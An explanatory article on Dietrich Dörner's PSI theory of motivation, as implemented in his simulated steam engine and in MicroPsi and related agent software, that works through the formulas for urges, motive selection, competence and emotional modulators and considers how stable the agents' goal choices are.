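# Dörner's PSI theory as a drive system for AI agents, and whether its goal choices stay stable

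## What is PSI theory, and where did it come from?

PSI theory explains behaviour as the regulation of several competing needs. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues at the University of Bamberg in Germany developed it in the 1990s, writing much of it as computer programs so that they could watch it run. The theory covers perception, memory, planning and emotion as well as motivation. Programmers have since used its motivational part as a drive system for artificial agents, the component that determines what an agent pursues at a given moment. Whether such an agent's priorities would stay stable and predictable depends on the details of the mechanism, which are easiest to see in the toy world that Dörner's group built for it.

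### A steam engine on an island

*Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Ψ"), by Dörner, Schaub and Detje, describes a simulated steam engine that drives around an island on wheels. It has a large eye and two nose-like organs, one for sensing moist air and one for smelling oil. Its boiler needs water, which the engine sucks up from puddles and ponds, and its burner needs oil, which it gets from sunflowers and hazelnuts. Falling rocks can damage its outer skin, and rough stretches can wear out its axle bearings. Sensors register this damage as pain.

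The island has 45 places, each with a particular combination of trees, bushes, stones and water. The engine can try to move in eight compass directions, and it can take, sift, suck, hammer or shake objects. Many moves work only under certain conditions. For example, going east from a place with a tree and a puddle may succeed only if two tufts of grass also grow there. The engine starts without a map, so it has to learn where the water is, how to reach it and which places hurt it.

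The engine also uses up water and fuel constantly, and a patch of sunflowers restores only the fuel. It eventually has to leave a place that meets one need well to meet another.

Dörner's group deliberately chose a machine to show that their principles do not depend on biology. In *Der agentenorientierte, sozionische Ansatz mit PSI* ("The agent-oriented, socionic approach with PSI"), Dörner, Levi and colleagues describe a related version of the simulation in which the engine, named James, has the job of collecting "nucleotides", imaginary lumps of harmless fuel for nuclear power stations. They note that any other job would do. James is therefore close to what an engineer would want from an artificial agent, since it has both an assigned task and needs it must meet to keep working.

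### Why Dörner did not model thinking alone

*Das Leben von Ψ* opens with the engine thirsty. It dimly remembers drinking at a place with tufts of grass, a tree and a shrub, but it is now among dunes and can't recall a route there. It tries moves more or less at random and drives into an area where rocks fall from a crumbling cliff. It has been there before and remembers the place as one to avoid, but its thirst pushes it to go there anyway.

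A model of only the engine's memory and planning would predict a detour around the cliff, which illustrates Dörner's argument against studying cognition alone. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had called for a unified theory of cognition. Dörner and colleagues reply that such a theory would not be enough, because thinking, feeling and wanting are too closely linked to study separately. Somebody working on a hard problem gets annoyed, then proud of an idea, then helpless when the idea fails. Their goal may change too. If they find that the problem has no solution, they may give up on solving it and try only not to look foolish. A model of pure problem solving holds the goal fixed, so it can't represent that change.

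The argument came out of Dörner's field, the study of complex problem solving. Researchers in this field have people work with computer simulations containing many linked variables, some of them hidden, that keep changing whether or not the person acts. In *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*, Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017) quote a participant thinking aloud as he directs fire engines and helicopters against simulated forest fires. He cannot work out how the helicopters pick up water, says that this is making him mad, and watches the forest burn. They interpret his words as showing a need to make the situation predictable and a need to feel able to cope with it. Their reading is plausible, but they also find the safety and esteem needs of Abraham Maslow's older theory in the same transcript. The example therefore supports including motivation in a model of problem solving,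 but is much weaker evidence that PSI has the right motives.

Dörner's group tried to explain mental processes by constructing them, a method they called "synthetic psychology". A program has to be more exact than a verbal theory, and its failures are visible. The group itself described the first versions of the engine as pitiful imitations of human behaviour.

### From thirst to intention

In a PSI agent, a *need* is an internal variable that the agent must keep near a target level. Dörner's group draws each need as a leaking tank, a picture they trace to Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian researcher of animal behaviour. For thirst the tank is nearly literal, since the engine carries water and steadily loses it. The target level is the *set point*, and the *deficit* is how far the present level falls below it. If the tank should hold ten litres and holds six, the deficit is four litres.

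A deficit in a tank affects behaviour only when a sensor signals it to the rest of the system. This signal is the *urge*. It grows with the size of the deficit and, in Dörner's version, also with how long the deficit has lasted, so a small but long-lasting deficit can produce a stronger urge than a large one that has just begun.

An urge has no direction of its own. A newly started engine with a low tank has an urge to drink but doesn't know where to find water. It needs a *goal*, a situation in which it can perform the act that refills the tank. It learns goals from experience. Once the engine has drunk at a place with a broadleaf tree, two tufts of grass, a hazel bush and a puddle, its memory links that place to the water urge, and it recalls the place the next time it is thirsty. It also links pain to places where rocks fell, and these become negative goals, which it tries to avoid.

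An urge joined to a goal, or to a plan for reaching one, is a *motive*. The engine may have several motives at once, such as water at the pond and oil at the sunflowers, and they compete for control of its wheels. A selector picks one, in the simplest case the motive with the highest product of urge and expected success. The selected motive becomes the *intention*. For Dörner's group, an intention to drink includes the thirst, the pond, the actions that might help, any plan made so far and a record of failed attempts. Together, these make up the engine's entire working memory.

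The underlying idea is *homeostasis*, which means holding internal conditions near their targets while the surroundings push them away. A refrigerator does this with one variable and one response. Dörner and colleagues mention the refrigerator but decline to discuss whether it too should count as alive. They do maintain that developing such a control loop further leads to systems that are hard not to call "living". The engine differs from the refrigerator in having several more loops, a single body that all of them share, and goals that nobody supplied in advance.

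The word "need" is hard to translate between the German and English literature. Its dictionary equivalent is *Bedürfnis*, but Dörner defines a *Bedürfnis* as the signal, not the variable behind it. Joscha Bach, the computer scientist who did most to bring the theory into artificial intelligence, draws the distinctions differently. His *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* (2012) describes a "demand", which has a target value, and an "urge", which represents the deviation from that value. In later work he mostly uses "need" for the tank itself.

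| Term | In the thirsty engine | Dörner's German | Bach's English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | the water level that the engine must keep up | *Kessel* (tank) | demand, later need |
| Set point | ten litres | *Sollzustand* | target value |
| Deficit | the missing four litres | *Bedarf* | deviation from the target |
| Urge | the signal that water is short | *Bedürfnis* | urge |

The difference matters when comparing two models. "The need rises" means that the agent's deficit grows if "need" translates *Bedürfnis*, but that it shrinks if "need" follows Bach's later usage.

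### Which needs, and who decides

Güss and colleagues list five kinds of human need: existential needs (thirst, hunger and the avoidance of pain), sexuality, *affiliation* (the need to belong to a group), *certainty* (the need for a predictable environment) and *competence* (the need to be able to cope).

Certainty, competence and affiliation are needs for information rather than for materials such as water and oil, and signals fill or drain their tanks. A correct prediction raises certainty and a wrong one lowers it, whether or not the event is welcome. For example, a walker who predicts a thunderstorm gains certainty when it comes, even though it soaks him. Competence rises whenever the agent satisfies a need or its action has any effect at all. Dörner's group gives the example of wrecking a telephone box. Competence falls as long as any need stays unmet.

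These rules link the tanks. When the engine is thirsty and cannot recall anywhere to drink, its water level drops, its ignorance counts as an uncertainty signal, and its unmet thirst also drains competence. The agent then has three shortages, and its behaviour may be a response to any of them.

Affiliation works through what Dörner's group, following the economist Kenneth Boulding, calls legitimacy signals, which are signs from others that one is acceptable to them. For people, these include smiles and stroking. A group can also teach its members new signals, so that a punk, for example, feels better on seeing someone else with a mohawk. A solitary engine doesn't need affiliation, but Dörner and colleagues added it to James to study whether a population of such agents would form bonds and groups, and whether altruism or conflict would follow.

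The list of needs has changed. In 2012 Bach sorted the needs into physiological, social and cognitive ones, and added two. *Internal legitimacy* is the need to live up to norms that the agent has made its own, roughly a sense of honour. *Aesthetics* is a need for order and for better representations of the world, or for particular pleasing stimuli. He called his list of social needs incomplete, noting that it left out sexuality. Later versions of his model also include nurturing (reducing another agent's suffering), status, justice, affection in the sense of courtship, and intimacy. Nobody has derived either list from a more basic principle, so the designer of an artificial agent has to choose which needs to include.

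Survival is on neither list. Bach treats it as "an abstract concept and not a demand itself". The engine survives because it attends to water, oil and damage. If those three needs were met and a different danger approached, it would have no urge to respond.

The designer also has to choose numerical settings for each need. Güss and colleagues attribute differences between people partly to different set points and to how readily a deviation from them registers. Bach gives every need a weight relative to the others, a gain from each satisfaction, a loss from each frustration and a rate of decay, which is the size of the leak. He proposes that these settings can reproduce personality. For example, an agent whose certainty and competence drain fast, and drop sharply with each failure, should behave like an anxious person. At the time, Bach had tried this only in simple simulations with several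 agents.

PSI theory also has no fixed ranking of needs. In Maslow's hierarchy, by contrast, people must satisfy their needs for food and safety before esteem can motivate them. In PSI theory, an engine that needs water but has no chance of reaching it may turn to a goal it can achieve. This makes the agent adaptable, but it also means that nobody can infer the agent's priorities from the list of its needs.

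### From Bamberg to AI software

Dörner and colleagues cite work on the computer version from 1994 onwards. Dörner set out the full theory in two German books, *Bauplan für eine Seele* ("Blueprint for a Soul", 1999) and *Die Mechanik des Seelenwagens* ("The Mechanics of the Soul's Carriage", 2002). He wrote the second with six colleagues.

Bach based his own system, MicroPsi, mainly on Dörner's theory, which computer scientists had largely overlooked. The MicroPsi Project's page *From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Consciousness* attributes this to the theory having been formulated within psychology, and the fact that Dörner's two books were in German probably contributed. In *Designing Agents with MicroPsi Node Nets*, Bach and Vuine (2003) aimed to restate Dörner's ideas more abstractly and formally, and to extend them where a working agent required it. The two groups stayed in touch,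 and Bach's list of *Publications regarding the project* includes joint presentations with Dörner in 2005 and 2006. Bach (2009) published a book-length account in English, *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence PSI*, and a second generation of the software followed in 2012.

Another descendant, OpenPsi, belongs to OpenCog, an open-source project that aims at general artificial intelligence. Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller presented the first version in *OpenPsi* (2011). In a longer journal article of the same name (2013), Cai, Goertzel and colleagues formalised part of Dörner's theory, borrowed some technical ideas from MicroPsi, and used the result to control a virtual robot in a game world. Dörner and Güss's *PSI* (2013) is an account of the theory in English for psychologists, with some evidence for its validity. Julius Kuhl's Personality Systems Interactions theory is a different theory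 with the same abbreviation. According to *Becoming who you are* (Koole, Schlinkert and colleagues, 2018), it grew out of German research on the will and concerns how people carry out difficult intentions and learn from bad experiences.

The psychologists and the programmers wanted different things from the same mechanism. If an engine panics and drives under a cliff, Dörner counts this as a success as long as people under pressure do something similar, while an engineer counts it as a fault.

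In one of Dörner's recorded runs, set in a simplified world, much of the engine's trouble came from ignorance. Its thirst climbed for the first hundred time steps, and it injured itself repeatedly and almost died for lack of water. After it had learned the rules, it shuttled between two places, one for each material need, and avoided the dangerous ones. But even an engine that knows every pond can turn back for oil halfway to the water, turn round again as its thirst grows, and reach neither. It can also wait at a dried-up pond while its fuel runs out. A system with several needs and one body has to choose among them, and the engineering question is which rule it should use and under what conditions that rule lets one of the tanks run dry.

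## How does the agent choose which need to act on?

A PSI agent scores each possible course of action and follows the one with the highest score. It has to repeat the comparison often because its tanks keep leaking and its surroundings change. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (Volkmer and Alsabah, 2022) describes a simulated society of PSI agents. At every time step, each agent drains its tanks by the size of their leaks, forgets a little of what it knows, looks around and handles calls from other agents. It then checks, if necessary, whether its current motive should stay in control.

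Dörner's steam engine goes through a similar cycle, but no single formula defines that cycle. Programmers have implemented its steps differently, so two agents with the same needs in the same situation can make different choices.

### From a leak to an urge

Volkmer and Alsabah model the leak by lowering each tank by a fixed amount per time step, which differs between needs and between agents. Events also add to the tanks or take from them, but Bach points out that the leak forces an agent to keep replenishing them even when nothing good or bad happens to it.

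The agent must then convert the deficit into an urge. Dörner and colleagues give each need a component called a motivator, which receives a signal at every time step reporting the size of the deficit. The motivator adds up these signals, and its activity is the logarithm of the total:

urge = log (sum of the deficit signals so far)

Adding up the signals makes the total depend on how long a deficit lasts as well as how large it is. A deficit of one litre that lasts 50 steps gives a total of 50, while a deficit of eight litres that lasts five steps gives only 40. The logarithm limits the urge's growth, so that it rises steeply at first and then more and more slowly. If the deficit stays at four litres, the urge is about 1.4 after one step, 3.7 after ten and 6.0 after a hundred (using natural logarithms). After another hundred steps it has risen only to 6.7, so the urges of two long-neglected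 needs will be close together even if the engine has neglected one for twice as long. The total also has to shrink or restart when the engine drinks, because otherwise the urge to drink would persist even with a full tank.

Elsewhere in the same article, Dörner and colleagues describe the strength of a need as proportional to the deficit, and mention adding up the deficit over time as an option. The two rules differ because the proportional one ranks the eight-litre shortage above the one-litre shortage however long the smaller one has lasted.

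Recent versions of MicroPsi, Bach's system, use another formula. Levels run from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), so the deficit is 1 minus the level:

urge strength = weight × (1 − level)²

The weight is a fixed number for how much this need counts compared with the others. Squaring the deficit has the opposite effect to taking a logarithm, so the agent hardly reacts to small deficits, while a serious one dominates. With a weight of 1, a tank that is a tenth empty produces an urge of 0.01, a half-empty tank 0.25 and a tank four-fifths empty 0.64.

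Squaring the deficit also reduces the effect of the weights. A need with weight 2 and a deficit of 0.3 has an urge of 0.18. A need with weight 1 matches that urge at a deficit of about 0.42, whereas without squaring it would need a deficit of 0.6.

MicroPsi calculates urgency separately, because even a weak need may have only a short time in which the agent can satisfy it:

urgency = weight × ((k − time left) / k)²

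Here *k* is the period over which urgency builds up. If more time than that remains, urgency is zero. With a weight of 1 and a *k* of 20 steps, urgency is 0.06 when 15 steps remain, 0.25 when ten remain and 0.56 when five remain. Time may be short because a tank is about to reach a critical level or because something outside the agent is about to change. An agent with plenty of fuel can therefore have a weak urge to refuel but high urgency, if its only source of fuel is about to disappear.

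### How the agent learns its goals

The engine can't tell from an urge alone where to go, so it relies on links its memory has formed between urges and places. This memory is a running record of what the engine has perceived and done, and most of it fades quickly. But when a need falls or a new one arises, the engine strengthens the links between the entries from just before that event. These entries remain after those around them have faded, and they become the engine's knowledge of where to go and how to get there.

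Each link has a strength *s* between 0 and 1. To strengthen a link, the engine replaces *s* with (√*s* + *V*)². In each time step that the link goes unused, the engine replaces *s* with √(*s*² − *Z*). *V* and *Z* are small constants, both 0.02 in the article's examples. Strengthening raises a link of 0.05 to 0.059 and a link of 0.15 to 0.166, so the stronger link gains more. The stronger link also loses less to decay. A link of 0.9 loses about 0.011 in one step, while a link of 0.2 loses 0.059.

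The formula implies that an unused link lasts about *s*²/*Z* steps, which is 40 steps for the link of 0.9 and two for the link of 0.2. Each use strengthens a link, so the engine keeps a route it drives regularly but may soon lose one it has used only once. Dörner's group regards this forgetting as partly useful because it forces the engine to explore places again and leaves gaps in memories, which makes them more general. An incomplete memory of a pond matches more real ponds than a complete one, but it also matches some places that have no water.

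Bach (2016), in *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, presents goal learning as a small circuit. One indicator registers the size of the deficit and another registers changes in it. When the deficit shrinks, a pleasure signal links the urge to the present situation as a goal. When it grows, a displeasure signal marks the situation as one to avoid. The reinforcement also runs backwards along the agent's record of recent events, linking the situations that led to the goal into a chain that Bach calls a plan. A single drink from a pond can therefore teach the agent both that the pond is worth reaching and how it got there.

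Because the signals depend on changes in the deficit, an agent that drinks with a full tank learns nothing about the pond. The agent learns from pleasure but does not pursue it. Its urge to drink comes from the deficit, so once the tank is full, the memory of a pleasant drink gives it no reason to go back for another.

Volkmer and Alsabah's agents store what they learn on a map of hexagonal tiles, each with a value between −1 and 1 for every need. When an agent eats, the signal raises the energy value of the tile it is standing on and of nearby tiles, so the whole area looks like a promising source of energy. A tile one step away receives three-quarters of the signal, a tile two steps away half, and a tile three steps away a quarter.

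These values shrink towards zero over time, and the negative ones shrink faster. Volkmer and Alsabah chose this because psychological studies have found that people forget bad events sooner than good ones. As a result, an agent remembers where it ate for longer than where it got hurt. That makes sense in a model of people, but an engineer might well want an agent to remember where it got hurt for longer.

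### Expectation times value

Dörner's group calls the motive selector's rule the "expectation × value" principle. The urge is the value, and the engine's estimate of its chance of success is the expectation:

motive strength = urge × expected success

Suppose the engine's thirst is 0.8 and its hunger 0.5, but it has a 0.3 chance of finding water and a 0.7 chance of finding oil. Multiplying each need by its chance of success gives 0.24 for water and 0.35 for oil, so the engine looks for oil even though its thirst is stronger. Dörner and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that satisfying a strong need is worth more to the system than satisfying a weak one, and that it makes little sense to pursue a goal the system can't currently reach.

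Because the engine multiplies the strength of an urge by the chance of success, a hopeless goal scores zero. If the engine added the two numbers instead, an urge of 0.9 with no chance of success would score 0.9 and beat an urge of 0.4 with a 0.4 chance, which would score 0.8, so the engine would choose the hopeless goal.

This creates a problem for a new engine, which doesn't know where any water is. If it estimated its chance of finding some at zero, thirst could never gain control, and the engine would never search for water, which might teach it where to drink. Yet in one recorded run, Dörner's engine announces that it is hungry and doesn't know where to find fuel, then starts trying things. Its expected success must therefore stay above zero even when it has no plan. Its ignorance also drains its certainty tank, which gives it a separate reason to explore. Volkmer and Alsabah solve the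 problem by starting every new plan with a success probability of 1 and letting experience correct it.

Bach's slightly longer list of what turns a motive into an intention includes the relative strength of the urge, the expected probability of success, a selection threshold and opportunity. In Dörner's simple product, an opportunity can affect the choice only by raising the expected success. For example, if the engine drives past some sunflowers, oil becomes easier to get but no more valuable.

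### What the engine does with its intention

After selecting a motive, the engine first searches its memory for a way to reach the goal. It recalls past situations that resemble the present one and follows the record forward from each, checking whether any led to something like the goal. This search can fail because the engine has never made a trip from a similar situation to such a goal, or has forgotten it. It can also fail because each unsuccessful attempt lowers the engine's confidence that the search will work, which makes it give up too early.

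If the engine finds no complete route, it tries to build one by picking an action that is possible in the current situation, working out the result, and continuing from there. When a chain of actions leads nowhere, it goes back to an earlier point and tries a different branch. If planning fails too, it resorts to trial and error, preferring actions it has not yet tried in that situation.

Dörner and colleagues print a log from a simplified world in which six-digit codes stand for places and letters stand for actions. The thirsty engine is at 111 010 and is trying to reach 101 000, where it can drink. It rejects one sequence of actions because it would end up at 111 000, where it would get hurt. It then finds that the actions E, F and M should take it to 101 110, and goes there because that place is "quite similar" to the goal. It remembers that G and F lead from there to the water.

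The engine uses what it has learned about two places to guide this search. It compares its progress with the water place and rules out a route because of the painful place. Thirst started the search but does not determine these details. Failure can still affect the choice of motive, however, because long unsuccessful planning lowers the engine's competence, and at some point the engine stops planning.

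### A complete selection rule

Volkmer and Alsabah's agents don't plan in this way. Their programmers supplied a fixed set of action plans, such as exploring, visiting a known source of food, asking a neighbour for food or attacking someone. This makes the agents less flexible than Dörner's engine but allows the whole selection rule to fit into four lines:

- *n* = weight × deficit, for each need
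- *m′* = the sum over all needs of *n* × the satisfaction that the plan should bring
- *c* = ½ × level of the competence tank + ½ × the plan's success probability
- *m* = (*m′* + urgency) × *c*

Volkmer and Alsabah gave each need a weight because they thought eating should take priority over socialising when the deficits are equal. Pain avoidance has a weight of 3, energy has 2, and affiliation, certainty and competence have 1 each. Dörner's group had mentioned such weights only as a possibility. A tank above its set point counts as having no deficit.

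The agent learns the expected satisfaction and the success probability of each plan from experience. If it walks to the middle of a known food area and finds nothing, the plan fails and the agent lowers its estimates for it. Several plans can serve the same need, so after a failure the agent may look for food elsewhere without switching to another need.

The final number, *m*, is the motive strength. It belongs to a combination of a need and a plan, so the agent chooses a need and a plan for satisfying it at the same time.

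Because *m′* is a sum, a plan also scores higher if it would satisfy several needs. Suppose an agent has weighted deficits of 0.6 in energy and 0.25 each in affiliation, certainty and competence. A meal with an expected satisfaction of 0.5 for energy gives an *m′* of 0.30. A conversation with an expected satisfaction of 0.5 for each of the other three needs gives 0.375. If both plans are equally likely to work, the agent chooses the conversation, even though its weighted energy deficit is more than twice as large as any of the others.

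The expected satisfaction can also be negative. For example, an agent that attacks another may gain competence but get hurt. The rule multiplies the expected harm by the present deficit, so harm to a full tank does not lower *m′*. An unhurt agent with a competence deficit of 0.4 might expect an attack to bring 0.8 for competence and −0.5 for pain avoidance. The attack's *m′* is then 0.32, because the pain term is zero. If the agent already has a pain deficit of 0.2, the weight of 3 makes the pain term −0.30, and *m′* falls to 0.02.

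This fits Volkmer and Alsabah's remark that the risk of injury discourages attacks especially when an agent's health is low. Some of their agents did attack their neighbours early on, when most of their tanks were full. The rule reacts to shortages that already exist. To make an agent protect a full tank, a designer would have to make it consider the deficit that its plan would create.

### A worked example

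In this example, an agent has an energy deficit of 0.3 and a certainty deficit of 0.5, and its competence tank stands at 0.6. It can look for food or explore. The weights and the formula in the table are Volkmer and Alsabah's, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Food | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 2 | 1 |
| Expected satisfaction | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| *m′* | 0.30 | 0.30 |
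| Success probability | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| *c* | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Motive strength with no urgency | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Motive strength with food in view | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The two plans have the same *m′* because energy has twice the weight, which offsets its smaller deficit and the slightly greater satisfaction expected from exploring. The agent explores because that plan is more likely to succeed.

While exploring, the agent comes across some food. Volkmer and Alsabah describe this case and handle it by raising the urgency of collecting food. With an urgency of 0.2, the score for food becomes (0.30 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.25, which is higher than the 0.21 for exploring, even though the agent is no hungrier. Because urgency is added separately in the formula, it could make an agent collect food even with no energy deficit, unless the designer makes urgency depend on the deficit.

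Other versions of the rule would give a different result. Dörner's simple product, with the deficits as unweighted urges, gives food 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and exploring 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Even if the sight of food makes success certain, food scores only 0.30, so the agent walks past it. Multiplying MicroPsi's squared and weighted urges by expected success, without urgency, gives 0.18 for food in plain view and 0.20 for exploring, so the agent still walks past the food, though by a narrow margin.

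### The selection threshold

Under Volkmer and Alsabah's rule, food now has the higher score, but that alone isn't enough for the agent to change course. Motive strengths shift a little at almost every time step. If the agent always followed the highest score, two motives of similar strength could take turns controlling it, and it might make no progress towards either goal. Volkmer and Alsabah call this "fluttering". To prevent it, they protect the current motive with a *selection threshold*, the margin by which a rival motive must beat the current one to replace it:

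switch only if rival's strength > current motive's strength + threshold

They set the threshold at 0.02, which was enough to prevent fluttering in their simulation. In the example, food must exceed 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.23 to take over. It has 0.25, so the agent stops exploring and goes to eat. With a threshold of 0.05, food would have to exceed 0.26, so the agent would keep exploring with the food in sight. For the agent to switch, the urgency of the food would have to exceed 0.16 with the 0.02 threshold and 0.22 with the 0.05 threshold.

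The threshold blocks switches caused by small differences in score, but a large change can still make the agent switch. Suppose the agent sets off towards the food and another agent gets there first. The urgency disappears and the score for food falls back to 0.15. Exploring, at 0.21, now leads by more than the 0.02 threshold, so the agent turns round, having gained nothing from the detour.

The effect of a threshold also depends on the size of the scores. A margin of 0.02 is about a tenth of the agent's score for exploring. If a designer doubled all the scores, the same threshold would offer only half as much protection in relative terms. A designer therefore can't simply copy 0.02 into an agent with a different scoring formula.

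Dörner and colleagues describe the selection threshold as the degree to which the engine concentrates on its current intention. A high threshold helps the engine finish what it is doing because little can distract it, but they note that it can also make the engine miss a sudden opportunity or fail to respond to an unexpected danger. For example, an engine on its way to the pond may drive past sunflowers that it will need an hour later, or keep going when rocks start to fall. A single fixed threshold is therefore unlikely to suit every situation, and in Dörner's engine the threshold changes with the engine's level of activation.

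## How do competence and emotion alter the choice?

Two engines with the same water level, fuel and map can choose differently if one has just failed several times in a row. Repeated failure lowers competence, which enters the selection rule in two places. It is part of the agent's estimate of its chances, so it changes the strength of every motive. It is also a tank of its own, and a deficit in it produces a motive that competes with thirst and hunger. Outside the rule, competence also helps set the modulators, a group of parameters that includes the selection threshold. PSI theory explains emotion as the combined state of these modulators.

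### Competence as an estimate

Dörner divides the estimate into two parts. *Epistemic competence* is the agent's knowledge of how likely its known plans are to work in the present situation. *General competence* is its ability to find a way when it has no such plan. Meck (2013) explains where the two values come from in a Bamberg dissertation, *Komplexitätsmanagement als Kompetenzmanagement* ("Managing complexity as managing competence"). For epistemic competence, a route that leads straight to the pond has a success probability of 1, and each step with an uncertain outcome lowers it. General competence is harder to measure. Pleasure is a poor measure because an agent that drinks after a long thirst gets a strong pleasure signal, though the long thirst is hardly a sign of skill. Dörner therefore uses the level of displeasure, which stays low in an agent that removes its deficits quickly.

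Meck adds the two parts together so that the overall estimate is high if either part is high. The estimate of success can therefore be above zero even when the engine has no plan.

Adding the two parts also means that a loss of general competence can change which motive wins. If it cut every motive by the same percentage, the ranking would stay the same. Volkmer and Alsabah's rule, which averages the competence level and the plan's success probability, shows the difference. In this invented example, *m′* is again the expected satisfaction weighted by the agent's needs, and neither plan is urgent:

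| | Food | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| *m′* | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Success probability of the plan | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Motive strength with competence at 1.0 | 0.325 | 0.285 |
| Motive strength with competence at 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.165 |

When the agent is confident, it looks for food. After a run of failures it explores instead, although it is just as hungry as before and its plans are just as likely to work. Low competence makes it choose the plan it is surer of over the one that serves its more pressing need.

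MicroPsi instead multiplies the level of the competence tank by the agent's skill at the current goal and takes the square root. Bach calls the result "general competence", but "blended competence" is a clearer name because it already includes skill at the task. With a tank at 0.9 and a skill of 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the blended competence is 0.3. With no skill, it is zero however full the tank is. Dörner wanted past success to carry an agent into unfamiliar tasks, but under this formula it can't unless the agent has some relevant skill.

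### Competence as a need

Competence is the only need that an agent can also fill by satisfying its other needs, so an agent low on competence has many remedies, some unrelated to what went wrong. Dörner and colleagues mention throwing a teacup at the wall, eating a slice of cake, and working on a difficult but manageable problem. People may also look for company, because someone who likes them will probably help them if necessary.

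Meck argues that complex problems threaten competence so much that the need for it can become the strongest motive. She imagines someone in the middle of such a problem who starts planning the team's lunch in meticulous detail. Planning lunch doesn't help solve the problem, but it is something the person can control. Meck notes that this sense of control could also be described as power over things or people. For an artificial agent, her argument implies that failing at an assigned job can create a motive that competes with doing the job.

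This explanation is easy to overuse, since almost any irrelevant behaviour could be called a search for competence after the fact. Meck herself criticises the psychologist Kurt Lewin's field theory as too vague to explain how a feeling of control changes behaviour. The problem is smaller in a computer model, because a programmer can read the level of the competence tank before the agent acts. With people, researchers would need an independent measure of that level.

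### Four settings that change how the agent acts

A modulator changes how the agent thinks and acts, not what it wants. In MicroPsi, each modulator has a baseline, upper and lower limits, a response speed and a return time to that baseline, so it moves gradually towards the values below.

*Arousal* is general readiness to act. In Dörner's engine it rises with the number and strength of the active urges, and takes the form of higher steam pressure, the machine's counterpart to a faster heartbeat and tenser muscles. MicroPsi also counts urgency:

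arousal = (combined urge + combined urgency) / largest weight − 1

Arousal lies between −1 and 1. When MicroPsi combines urges, each additional urge adds less as the total approaches a limit. With all weights at 1, two urges of 0.5 combine to 0.75. If neither is urgent, arousal moves towards −0.25, and if their combined urgency is 0.5, it moves towards 0.25. An aroused agent spends more energy, responds more strongly to what it senses and reacts faster. Arousal falls as the agent satisfies its needs or the time pressure eases.

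*Resolution level* is how precisely the agent compares situations and makes plans. In Dörner's engine, high arousal lowers it. In MicroPsi, a strong urge behind the current goal raises it and urgency lowers it. A strong need with plenty of time therefore makes a MicroPsi agent more careful, but can make Dörner's engine careless. When the resolution level is low, the engine may mistake a place that resembles the pond for the pond itself, or try an action whose conditions are not met. It also makes short, rough plans and considers few alternatives. Dörner and colleagues point out that such plans are also too optimistic, which strengthens the motives they serve.

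The *selection threshold*, called *focus* in MicroPsi, makes it harder for rival goals to replace the current one. Dörner ties it to arousal, and his engine, when highly activated, rushes toward its goal without looking left or right. In MicroPsi, focus rises with the strength and urgency of the current goal and falls when blended competence is low. Higher focus also narrows the agent's attention and strengthens the pleasure and pain signals for the need it is trying to satisfy. The agent learns from those signals, so it learns more from the outcome of a goal when its focus is high.

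*Securing rate* is how often the agent checks its surroundings. In Dörner's engine it rises when certainty falls, because an agent that can't predict its environment should be ready for anything. In MicroPsi, low competence and a large certainty deficit raise it, while a strong and urgent motive lowers it. Frequent checks help the agent notice dangers such as a falling rock, but leave it less time to carry out its plans. If certainty is very low, the agent in Dörner's engine does almost nothing but look for danger, and its behaviour loses nearly all consistency.

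In Dörner's engine, a sudden event temporarily changes certainty by more than its lasting effect. If certainty stands at 0.9 and a surprise is worth 0.1, certainty first drops to 0.7 and then recovers to 0.8. During the dip, arousal jumps and the engine usually sets aside its intention for a while to look around, which an observer would call a fright. Competence overshoots in the same way, so a sudden failure affects behaviour more than a slow decline to the same level.

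MicroPsi has two further modulators. *Valence* is the balance of pleasure and pain. *Dominance* influences whether the agent approaches or retreats. It equals blended competence plus skill at the current goal, minus 1. If the agent's competence tank is at 0.9, a skill of 0.1 gives a dominance of −0.6, so the agent tends to retreat, while a skill of 0.9 gives 0.8, so it tends to approach.

### Emotion without an emotion module

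Neither Dörner's engine nor MicroPsi contains a component for anger or fear. Dörner and Starker, in *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, describe emotion as a control system that tracks how unpredictable the environment is and how well the agent can cope with it. In anger, their main example, a sudden drop in competence raises arousal and lowers the resolution level. The agent then recalls only some of the actions open to it, plans roughly and does something quick and risky. When Dörner and Starker held arousal and resolution level constant, their agents broke down more often, so varying them helped on the island.

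An obstacle on the way to water shows how the same mechanism can produce different emotions. The obstacle is unexpected, so certainty falls and arousal rises. It is also hard to remove, so competence falls and arousal rises further. According to Dörner and colleagues, the engine's response depends on how much competence it has left:

- With very high competence, it stays calm and examines the obstacle.
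- With medium competence, it attacks the obstacle, partly to find out more about it and partly to have some effect. The attack may fail because the resolution level is low.
- With low competence, it flees, or approaches hesitantly and mostly watches.

The engine has the same thirst and the same goal in all three cases, so an observer who knew only its needs could not predict whether it would attack or flee.

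Dörner's group also describes an engine with low competence as cautious, slow to act and inclined to plan for longer. This seems to conflict with the account of anger, in which low competence leads to hasty action. Both can be true if a sudden drop in competence causes haste and a lasting shortage causes caution, but a programmer then has to decide how quickly haste should change to caution.

MicroPsi treats the names of emotions as labels for regions in the space of modulator settings. Joy combines positive valence with high arousal, and bliss combines positive valence with a high resolution level. Social emotions need more than modulators. Envy, for example, involves comparing another agent's status with one's own and judging that the other has not earned the difference. Dörner's engine cannot have pride, jealousy or grief, because it can't think about itself or its past. His group insists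 that the engine "feels" helpless when its competence is low. The modulators explain why it behaves helplessly, but they don't show whether it experiences anything.

### Which loops settle and which run away

Some of these effects correct themselves. When competence falls, the urge for competence grows, so the agent looks for something it can do, and success restores its competence. When certainty falls, the agent explores, which improves its predictions and restores certainty.

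A slower loop of this kind operates when everything is going well. Once Dörner's engine knew its routes to water and oil, it met each need so early that each satisfaction was small. Small satisfactions add little to the competence tank, which leaks, so competence sank although nothing had gone wrong. The engine eventually reported that it was bored, left its usual route and hurt itself. Such detours teach it about other places, which helps if a pond later dries up. To a supervisor, though, the engine would seem to abandon a working routine for no external reason.

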